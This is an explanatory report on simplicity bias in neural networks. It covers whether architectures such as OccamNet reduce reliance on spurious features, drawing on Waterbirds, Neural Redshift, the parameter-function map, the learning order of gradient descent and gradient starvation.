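# Simplicity bias and Occam-style architectures: can a built-in preference for simpler functions reduce reliance on spurious features?

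## What simplicity bias and spurious features are

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions when more complicated ones would fit equally well. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training sets those weights so that the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. Many researchers credit simplicity bias for trained networks usually getting new examples right too. Researchers also use it to explain why networks often rely on spurious features, which are properties of the input that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In 2022 three researchers proposed OccamNet, an image-classification design that strengthens the preference for simple solutions in order to reduce this reliance. It is named after Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not use more where less will do.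 Whether such a design can work depends on what "simple" means and on which feature of the input is simpler.

### Land birds and water birds

In the standard example, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and trained networks to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest.

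The bird's shape is the core feature here, meaning the property that determines the label and still predicts it when conditions change. The background is the spurious feature. Shortcut learning means relying on the background even though the shape is available. The dataset, Waterbirds, is still used as a benchmark. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses it to test a method that separates the bird from its surroundings, and also asks a vision-language model to classify the birds while ignoring the background.

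*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the spurious feature classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule gets it wrong. In Waterbirds, a gull over the sea is bias-aligned and a gull in a bamboo forest is bias-conflicting. About 240 of the dataset's 4,795 training images are bias-conflicting, and only 56 of those show a waterbird on land.

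Now take a classifier that looks at the background and nothing else. It gets every bias-aligned image right and every bias-conflicting image wrong, so it scores 95% on the training set. It also scores about 95% on new images collected in the same way, and nothing looks amiss. Two other measurements expose it:

- Unbiased test accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Half the waterbirds in such a set stand on land, and the background classifier scores 50%, no better than a coin toss. (With ten equally common classes it would score 10%.)
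- Worst-group accuracy comes from sorting the images into groups by label and spurious feature, four groups in this case, and reporting the group on which the model does worst. For the background classifier that figure is 0%.

Compare a classifier that goes by shape alone and errs on one bird in ten, whatever the background.

| Rule | Images like the training set | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Unbiased test | Worst group |
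|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Shape only, 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Anyone choosing between the two on the first column would pick the wrong one.

Real networks fall somewhere between these rules. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, by ordinary training, which means minimising the average training loss with no correction for spurious features (also called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). The network classified all the training images correctly. On test images it scored 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training set, and 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, which is close to the background-only rule. However, worst-group accuracy doesn't depend only on reliance on the background. A network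 may do badly on a group partly because it has seen few examples of it, and fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds.

### Why the training data do not settle the choice

Suppose that in a dataset, every image of a bird has a blue sky in the background, and no other image does. The label "bird" could then be predicted equally well from the bird's shape or from the sky. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) argues that the data contain no information to prefer one over the other, since the same images could just as well belong to a task about classifying backgrounds.

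At 95%, the background rule no longer has zero training error, because it misclassifies the 240 exceptions. A network can fit them by using shape, but it can also follow the background everywhere else and memorize those 240 images. Both functions have zero training error, and a large network can easily represent the second. The ResNet-50 above fitted all its exceptions and still misclassified 40% of the worst group at test time, so fitting them had not forced it to learn a rule about birds that worked on new images.

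*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example. Its training images show a star in the top right or bottom left corner, or a moon in one of the other two. At least three rules can tell the stars from the moons: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. A standard fully connected network, in which every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer, learned to use location. Its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed position.

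A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions of low complexity, by some stated measure. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes it as one of many inductive biases that networks probably have. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) argues that deep networks do not always favour the simpler solution.

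### Capacity, preference and where a preference comes from

A preference for simple functions is different from an inability to represent complicated ones. Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent, while a simplicity preference affects which of them training tends to find. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates the difference with polynomials. A polynomial of degree 2 has low capacity because it can bend only once, whatever the data look like. One of degree 15 can bend many times, and with few data points it often bends where it should not. A third model keeps degree 15 but adds a penalty γʲwⱼ² to the loss for the coefficient wⱼ of each power j, with γ greater than 1 so that higher powers are penalized more. This model fits a straight line when the points lie on one, but can still bend when the data require it. In tests on three target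 functions, it matched or outperformed the other two at every training set size.

Capacity and the preference for simplicity are also separate in neural networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that adding units to a layer raises a network's capacity but doesn't change the level of complexity it is biased toward. A design can therefore favour simple functions without ruling out complicated ones, and OccamNet is an example.

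Geirhos and colleagues name four sources of inductive bias: the network's architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimizer, which adjusts the weights. This report uses "structural prior" for an inductive bias that comes from the architecture alone. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this would have kept it from using location in their stars and moons task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a subtler architectural change in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. They replaced the activation function, the fixed non-linear function applied to each unit's input, and found that different replacements steered learning towards different image features.

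The loss plays a part because the usual classification loss does little to drive further learning once a network has found a simple predictor. The optimizer also matters. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit, then tested them on images in which pixel and digit disagreed. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the classic optimizer, relied on the digit more often than the pixel, but one trained on the same images with Muon, a newer and faster optimizer, relied on the pixel more often. Attributing a change in feature use to an architecture therefore requires holding the other three sources fixed.

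Inductive bias also explains why a spurious feature is not always harmful. Nam and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.34% accuracy on an unbiased test, against 96.41% after training on unbiased images. When the network instead had to name the colour, which made the digit the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature misleads a network only when it is "easier" to learn than the core feature. But they judged which feature was easier from these same results. Predicting which feature a network will use requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on knowing the outcome in advance.

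### Six meanings of "simple"

The literature offers several such measures, and they do not always rank two features in the same order.

- Few pieces in the decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted class changes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the fewest straight pieces that a boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. The count ignores how many pixels are involved, so a flat boundary across thousands of pixels ranks as simpler than a bent one across two.
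- Low frequency, one of the measures in *Neural Redshift*: the output changes slowly as the input changes. A single abrupt step needs only one boundary piece, yet it contains high frequencies.
- Compressibility, from the same paper: a standard compression program can shrink the list of the function's outputs. Fine, regular stripes compress very well although their frequency is high.
- Few layers used. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *OccamNets*, count a prediction as simpler if the network can make it part of the way through. This depends on what the early layers happen to compute, and a rule that is short to state, such as "two opposite corners have the same colour", may need many layers in a network that starts from small patches.
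- Few inputs used, the other preference built into OccamNet, which favours predictions that draw on few image locations. By this count a background that fills most of the picture is more complex than the bird in front of it.
- Few bits to describe. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure the length of the shortest description of the model. A watermark in a single column of pixels uses few inputs, but a model that reads it needs many bits if it has to store a long list of arbitrary patterns.

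Some of these disagreements matter little in practice. Teney and colleagues found that frequency and compressibility rose and fell together in networks with random weights. The count of inputs matters more, because a feature that involves many inputs can still be easy for a network to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained an 18-layer network on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied on the larger shape more than an optimal classifier would, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. A large background is therefore complex if one counts image locations, but still highly available to the network.

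### Two opposed expectations

Shrestha and colleagues expect a network to drop spurious features when its designer strengthens its preference for simplicity. Their main test uses images of handwritten digits with six spurious features, including the digit's colour, its size and the texture behind it, each of which matches the digit in 95% of the training images. They argue that the most complex hypothesis uses all of these cues, while a simple one uses only the digit's shape. Ordinary networks use their full depth and every image location for every example, and on this view that excess allows them to use the unnecessary cues.

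Shah and colleagues expect the reverse. They give the example of a classifier that distinguishes white swans from bears. Colour separates most of the pictures with a very simple boundary but fails on polar bears, while shape gets almost everything right but needs a complicated boundary. A network with a strong preference for simplicity will use colour. In their constructed datasets, Shah and colleagues found networks that relied exclusively on the simplest feature and ignored more complex ones that predicted the label just as well. They conjecture that the same holds more widely, with image backgrounds as the simple feature. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem to grow with task complexity, which is that more complex tasks have more spurious patterns that are simpler than the task itself.

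The two arguments compare different things. Shrestha and colleagues compare a rule that uses one feature, the shape, with a rule that uses all seven. Shah and colleagues compare one feature with another. A rule that used only the digit's colour would use as few features as a rule that used only its shape, and it would be right on 95% of the training images, so the hopeful argument also needs a reason for the network to keep the shape and drop the colour. Marty and colleagues allow for both comparisons. They call simplicity bias a "double-edged sword" because, in their account, the core feature can be more complex than a spurious shortcut but simpler than a rule that combines everything in the image.

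## How network structure makes simple functions more likely

Both expectations assume that networks favour simple functions and that a designer can strengthen this tendency. Whether a designer can do this depends on where the tendency comes from. If it came only from the optimizer, changing a network's layers would have little effect on it. Researchers have tried to isolate structure's contribution by examining networks before training.

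### Complexity before training

An untrained network already computes a function, just not a useful one. Its weights are random numbers, so no data, loss or optimizer has influenced it. If nearly all random draws give simple functions, the cause has to be the architecture, together with the range from which the weights come. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues ran this test in three steps:

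1. Build a network with two inputs and one output, and draw its weights at random. Each weight lies between −s and s, with s = α√(6/(n_in + n_out)), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. Setting α to 1 gives a common starting range for training, and a larger α gives larger weights.
2. Evaluate the network at every point of a 64 × 64 grid. Plotted as shades of grey, the 4,096 outputs form an image, which looks like a smooth gradient if the function is simple and like television static if it is very complex.
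3. Compute the complexity of the image, and average over many draws.

They used three measures of complexity. The first relies on a Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of waves. If |f̃(k)| is the strength of the wave with frequency k, the complexity is

C(f) = Σₖ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σₖ |f̃(k)|

which is the average frequency, weighted by strength. A function with strength 3 at frequency 1 and strength 1 at frequency 9 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3. So does a function with a single wave of frequency 3, and the measure cannot tell them apart. Teney and colleagues checked that the spectra of their random networks had only one peak, which makes the average a fair summary.

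The second measure takes the same average, but with polynomials instead of waves and their order instead of frequency. A plain slope needs only the lowest-order terms, so it scores low. The third measure rounds the outputs to ten levels, reads them column by column and applies Lempel-Ziv compression. This builds a dictionary of the patterns it finds, and the size of that dictionary is the complexity.

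The simplest networks tested were stacks of fully connected layers with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Nearly every random draw of weights produced a function with low complexity by all three measures. These networks can also represent complicated functions, but only with precisely matched weights, which random draws almost never produce.

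### Which components matter

Changing one component at a time gave the following pattern.

| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Width (units per layer) | Other activation functions, such as tanh, Gaussian and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the biases | Large weights |
| Layer normalization | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplicative gating |

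Depth and large weights greatly raise complexity in networks with tanh or sine activations, but have almost no effect in plain ReLU networks. This is because a ReLU's output scales with its input, so doubling a layer's weights and biases doubles the output without changing its shape. A tanh unit levels off at −1 and 1, so larger weights turn a gentle slope into an abrupt step. Larger weights make a sine unit oscillate more times over the same interval.

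Layer normalization rescales the values inside a layer to zero mean and unit variance before they reach the activation function, so the size of the weights no longer matters. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which lets the signal bypass the stacked non-linearities that make deep networks more complex. Gating multiplies two internal signals, and it raised complexity even in ReLU networks, probably because the product of two waves contains a wave at the sum of their frequencies. Width does not affect complexity because the contributions of a layer's units average out to a result that does not depend on the number of units.

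Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain both kinds of component in the table. Their attention layers multiply signals, which favors complex functions, while their normalization layers and residual connections favor simple ones. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and found them fairly compressible. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made the sequences more compressible, and using tanh or sine made them less so. These tests were small. *SimBa* (2024) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Its network combines normalization with residual blocks specifically to build in a simplicity bias.

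### A network with no preferred frequency

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. It has one hidden layer of sine units, whose input weights are fixed so that each unit produces one wave of a Fourier transform. Training can change only the strength and position of each wave. With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong, and the output looks like white noise.

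This network, trained on 40% of the pixels of a small photograph, reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its output for the rest looked random. Many combinations of waves match the known pixels but differ between them, and nothing in this network favours the smooth ones. ReLU networks trained on the same pixels filled the gaps smoothly but lost some fine detail.

Some preference is therefore necessary, but a preference for low complexity is not always the right one. In another task, the inputs are lists of whole numbers, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the label flips as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the version with 10, but with 7 and 4 they fitted the training data and failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned how strongly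 the activations responded.

The preference also persists during training. After training networks on the photograph, Teney and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks fell back to low complexity. Networks with tanh or sine activations kept some of the complexity they had gained, because it came from larger weights. In a preliminary experiment, ReLU networks trained first on high-frequency waves and then on lower-frequency ones eventually lost the high frequencies. Teney and colleagues conclude that an architecture with more complex random functions should also give more complex trained ones, but they cannot predict by how much.

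### From weights to functions

Earlier work examined how many settings of a network's weights produce each function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) define the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. It maps each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

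Their test network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a yes-or-no output. Seven binary inputs allow 128 input patterns, and a function assigns an answer to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network can express almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly in ten billion random draws, although repeats would almost never occur if all functions were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which gives the most common one about 1% of all draws. Extrapolated to every function, this law implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can directly show only about ten.

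The common functions were also compressible. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability of the function f under random weights, K(f) approximates the length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The bound only limits how probable a complex function can be. It does not prove that a map is biased, so the counting experiment was necessary.

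In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) show that a function that fits in a small network occupies an enormous volume of a larger network's weight space. Suppose that a small ReLU network, w units wide and d layers deep, fits the data, and embed it in a large one of width W and depth D. Only the weights that feed the w units in use, roughly wW per layer, need particular values. The rest of the W² weights per layer can take almost any value. Madhow and Wang prove that a large network drawn uniformly from all those that fit n training examples has, with high probability, an error rate on new inputs of at most order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not rule out reliance on a spurious feature.

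The 2018 experiments could not test whether weakening the simplicity bias harms learning, because the bias of a ReLU network hardly changes with the scale of its weights. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues instead used tanh networks, in which larger random weights weaken the bias. They kept the problem with seven binary inputs. For each weight scale, they drew the weights of a ten-layer network 10⁸ times to estimate the prior over functions, meaning the share of random weight settings that produce each function. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and at 8 the bias was weaker.

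They then trained each version until it fitted 64 of the 128 input patterns, and tested it on the other 64. The version with large weights made significantly more errors on simple target functions, and both versions did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half does no better than chance on the test half, much like the network with no preferred frequency.

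Even under the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. This was not enough because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability 2^(−K), the growth in number cancels the fall in probability and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues measured for the small weights. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total at each level grows as 2^(0.1K), and functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times more likely than those of complexity 20. A modest weakening of the bias can therefore shift a network from mostly producing functions that are simple enough to mostly producing functions that are too complex.

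A level prior is less extreme than the grid result, in which virtually every ReLU network was simple. The inputs probably explain the difference, because neighbouring points on a fine grid are close together and tend to get similar outputs, while any two binary patterns differ by at least one full input.

The same tendency appeared on image data. Larger initial weights and more layers both worsened test accuracy for tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Mingard and colleagues could weaken their networks' simplicity bias but not strengthen it significantly. They warn that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find.

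### The order in which gradient descent learns

The rival explanation is that simplicity comes from gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps and finds simple functions first. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by asking how much of a network's success a simpler classifier could account for. Their measure is

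μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

where F stands for the network's predictions, L for those of a linear classifier and Y for the true labels. I(F; Y) is the information that the predictions carry about the labels. I(F; Y | L) is what they still add for someone who already knows the linear classifier's answers. If they add nothing, the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance.

Early in training, a linear classifier explained nearly all of the network's performance. One task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network had just matched the performance of the best linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels. A random classifier with the same performance accounted for only 31%, so equal performance alone does not explain the overlap. The network later outperformed the linear classifier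 but retained what the two had in common, even after it had fitted every training example.

Nakkiran and colleagues then compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each smaller network explained the 18-layer network's performance up to some point in training, and that point came later for networks with more layers. The phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks, however, and the researchers suggest that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

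Some theory supports such an order. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the "leap" of a target function, roughly the largest number of new inputs a learner must combine at once. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3 because no one or two of its inputs help predict it. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, since each term adds only one new input to the term before. They conjecture that training time grows as d^max(leap, 2) for inputs with d coordinates, and prove a version for two-layer networks under extra assumptions. With 100 coordinates, the product would then take about 100 times as long to learn as the sum, ignoring constants and logarithms.

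None of this shows that gradient descent alone causes the simplicity bias. Nakkiran and colleagues used standard architectures and left the cause of the early linear phase open. The same optimizer might learn in a different order in a network of sine units. In extremely wide networks, the explanations based on gradient descent and architecture merge. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) recounts that what gradient descent learns in that limit depends on the neural tangent kernel, which the architecture fixes at initialization. For common architectures, this kernel strongly favours simple functions.

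### Replacing the optimizer

A more direct comparison keeps the architecture and data but removes gradient descent. In this procedure, called guess and check, researchers draw random weights until a network fits the training set. A learner with no preference among functions would score at chance on unseen data, so any accuracy above chance must come from the network's structure. If gradient descent achieves higher accuracy, the difference is its own contribution, although it also works through the structure.

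Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared small convolutional networks with random weights to ones trained by gradient descent. They collected 2,000 of each, all of which fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images. Networks trained from the starting weights used in an earlier experiment averaged 83.6%, so the optimizer seemed to make almost no difference, but those trained from properly scaled starting weights averaged 96.3%. Extra width improved only the trained networks. Extra depth hurt both kinds about equally, so Peleg and Hein attribute its effect to the architecture.

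Sixteen images is a very small sample, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 by estimating how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. To make the calculation feasible, the study used small networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. The figures below are test accuracies for its basic model with ten classes, where chance is 10%. "Random" means the most common accuracy among networks that fit the training set.

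| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Network structure alone performs well above chance at every training-set size, and the advantage of gradient descent shrinks from around 30 points to 13.5 for digits and 9.1 for clothing as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the biases of structure and optimizer complement each other, and that the optimizer is essential when data are scarce. But a gap remains at 600 images, and it is unclear how far the result applies to large networks with ordinary weights.

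The answer may also differ between architectures. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied networks that reconstruct a matrix from partial measurements. For a class of activations that includes tanh, they proved that guess and check generalizes worse as width increases, until it is no better than ignoring the data. With no activation function and suitably normalized weights, it generalizes better as depth increases, until it is perfect. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed, so the two findings don't support a general rule that deeper networks have a more helpful bias.

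Training can also erase part of a network's initial bias. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every version fitted the training data. The spread fell to 4.3 points with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, and to zero under a standard, well-tuned recipe, which reached 94.2% accuracy. Small initial weights are therefore an unreliable way to build in a preference for simplicity. However, the experiment varied only the size of the initial weights, so it doesn't show whether training also erases biases from activation functions, normalization layers and residual connections, which stay in place throughout training.

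## Why simplicity bias often increases reliance on spurious features

Shah and colleagues expect a preference for simple functions to favour a spurious feature that is simpler than the core one, whether the preference comes from the model's structure or from gradient descent. They tested the effect of this preference on datasets in which they controlled each feature's complexity and how well it predicted the label.

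### Features of known complexity

Their measure of complexity is the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Each coordinate of their artificial inputs comes from one of three kinds of block:

- In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1, and negative ones between −1 and −0.1. One threshold at zero separates them.
- In a noisy linear block, a fraction p of the examples falls between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of label. The best threshold can only guess on these, so its accuracy is 1 − p/2.
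- In a k-slab block, the two classes occupy k alternating bands, and the boundary needs k − 1 pieces. A 3-slab block, for example, has negative examples in the middle and positive ones on both sides.

The dataset LMS-5 has one linear coordinate and 49 coordinates with five slabs each. Any one of the 50 determines the label. In a second dataset, MS-(5,7), the simplest coordinate has five slabs and the others have seven, which tests whether networks prefer the simplest feature even when it isn't linear.

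Shah and colleagues also built an image version, MNIST-CIFAR. Each image has a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. Images in one class always show a zero and a car, and images in the other always show a one and a truck. The digit is the simple feature, and the vehicle is the complex one.

To find out which feature a trained network uses, they replace that feature in every test example with a random value drawn independently of the label, changing nothing else. The network depended on the feature if performance falls to chance, and ignored it if performance doesn't change. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the network ranks every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 when it ranks them at random.

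| Dataset | Networks | Simplest feature randomized | All other features randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Four standard image networks | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

These networks kept none of their performance in the third column, where a network that combined several features would have kept some. Randomizing the complex features did not change the networks' confidence. They could have learned those features, since the same networks reached 100% accuracy from the slabs without the linear coordinate, and one of the image networks reached 95.4% on the photographs alone.

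The result held with 249 complex coordinates and a single simple one, with four activation functions and three optimizers, with dropout, and with initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. (Teney, Jiang and colleagues later had more success on such collages by letting the network learn its activation function.) Shah and colleagues also started training from a network that already classified perfectly by 7-slab coordinates, and it began to rely on a linear coordinate too once the data included one.

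### When the simplest feature is less reliable

All these features are perfect predictors, so a model can ignore most of them without losing accuracy until conditions change. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate noisy, so it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of 49 7-slab coordinates still predicted 100%. They trained six fully connected networks and chose the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and fell to about 50% when they randomized the linear coordinate. Simplicity bias therefore reduced accuracy even on new data from the same source, where it is supposed to help.

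Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the noisy examples without learning the slab rule that explained them.

Ensembling, a standard remedy that averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, also failed. On a noisier version of the data, where the linear coordinate predicted 75% of the labels, single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten all scored 75%, because every network used the same coordinate and made the same mistakes. Ensembles did help when all coordinates had five slabs, because different networks then used different coordinates. In that case, an ensemble of ten was about 20 percentage points more accurate than a single network. Training separate copies therefore adds variety only among equally simple features, which is why other methods force the networks to differ.

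The other remedy was adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered, within a fixed budget, to cause errors. In principle it should encourage the use of many features, since an attacker would then have to change them all. Shah and colleagues tested this on data with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab coordinates. A classifier that used all 20 could withstand changes of size 0.62, and one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand 0.30. After training, networks with 1,000 units per layer withstood changes of up to 0.25 by combining only 5-slab coordinates. For budgets of 0.30 and above, which require the 7-slabs, training failed and accuracy was 50%. On the collages, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to at least 98%, but the networks still did not use the photographs.

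### A proof for one linear and one 3-slab coordinate

Shah and colleagues also proved that gradient descent produces this behaviour in a simplified case. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input has d coordinates:

- x₁ = y, the linear coordinate.
- x₂ is +1 or −1 at random if y = +1, and 0 if y = −1. This is the 3-slab coordinate.
- The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random noise.

The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units and computes

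f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

The output weights vⱼ stay fixed at ±1/√k, and training changes only the input weights wᵢⱼ, which start out very small. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which gives no gradient for an example once y·f(x) is at least 1. The theorem also requires d to be large compared with √k log k and the number of training examples to be at least on the order of d².

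Under these assumptions, after a constant number of steps and with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, the test error is close to zero and the weights satisfy

|w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k and |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) · log d))

The weight on the linear coordinate is larger by a factor of order √d or more. With 10,000 coordinates, that is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The network doesn't learn to use the slab coordinate because the gradient contributions to its weight, w₂ⱼ, cancel. Every example pushes w₁ⱼ in the same direction, but half of the positive examples push w₂ⱼ up, the other half push it down, and the negative examples don't affect it. These pushes balance as long as w₂ⱼ is near zero, so it stays there. Meanwhile, w₁ⱼ grows to about 2/√k, which is just enough to bring every score to 1. The hinge loss is then zero, so the weights stop changing.

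The theorem applies to networks with a single hidden layer and small initial weights, trained briefly on two classes that a straight boundary can separate. It doesn't cover deeper networks or the more common cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero. Tsoy and Konstantinov removed some of these restrictions in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024). They studied two-layer networks with small initial weights and cross-entropy loss, on data that a straight boundary may not be able to separate. Early in training, the hidden units that matter line up along a few directions, which depend only on the data, so adding units doesn't add directions.

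Tsoy and Konstantinov followed training to its limit for one pattern, in which positive examples cluster at both ends of one axis and negative examples at both ends of another. The network keeps only four directions. This result depends on an assumption about how a four-unit network converges, which they support with simulations but do not prove.

### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy loss has its own way of stopping a network from learning a second feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory. The mechanism has four steps:

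1. At the start the network is unsure about every example, so every useful feature receives a gradient.
2. One feature raises the scores of the correct labels faster than the others.
3. Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient is proportional to its remaining error, which is the probability the network still gives to the wrong label. As the fast feature fits the example, that error shrinks.
4. The slow feature's gradient contains the same error as a factor, so it shrinks too, although the network has hardly learned that feature.

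A small logistic model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that each example has a spurious feature x₁ = 3y and a core feature x₂ = y. Both predict the label perfectly, but the spurious one is three times as large. The model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at zero, and the remaining error on every example is

r = 1/(1 + exp(3w₁ + w₂))

Gradient descent increases w₁ at the rate 3r and w₂ at the rate r. The table shows w₂ over training time t (the number of steps times a small learning rate) and compares it with a model given only the core feature.

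| t | Error r, both features | Core weight w₂, both features | Error r, core only | Core weight w₂, core only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.102 | 0.22 | 0.391 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.102 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 4.57 |

By t = 10 the spurious feature has brought the error down to 1%, and the core weight almost stops growing. At t = 100 the weights are w₁ = 2.07 and w₂ = 0.69. If the spurious feature now changes sign, the score for the correct label is −3 × 2.07 + 0.69 = −5.52, and the model gives 99.6% probability to the wrong answer. The model trained on only the core feature gives 99% to the right answer. If the spurious feature were ten times as large as the core feature instead of three times, w₂ would reach only 0.09.

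This dependence on strength is how Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing the strength s₁ of feature 1 lowers z₂*, the trained network's response to feature 2:

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

They prove that this happens whenever feature 1 is the stronger of two weakly coupled features. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. In a demonstration, an ordinary small network was trained on points in a plane, arranged so that it had to use both axes to separate the classes, and it learned a curved boundary. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes along the horizontal axis, the network ignored the vertical axis and its boundary ran very close to the data. Dropout, weight decay, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

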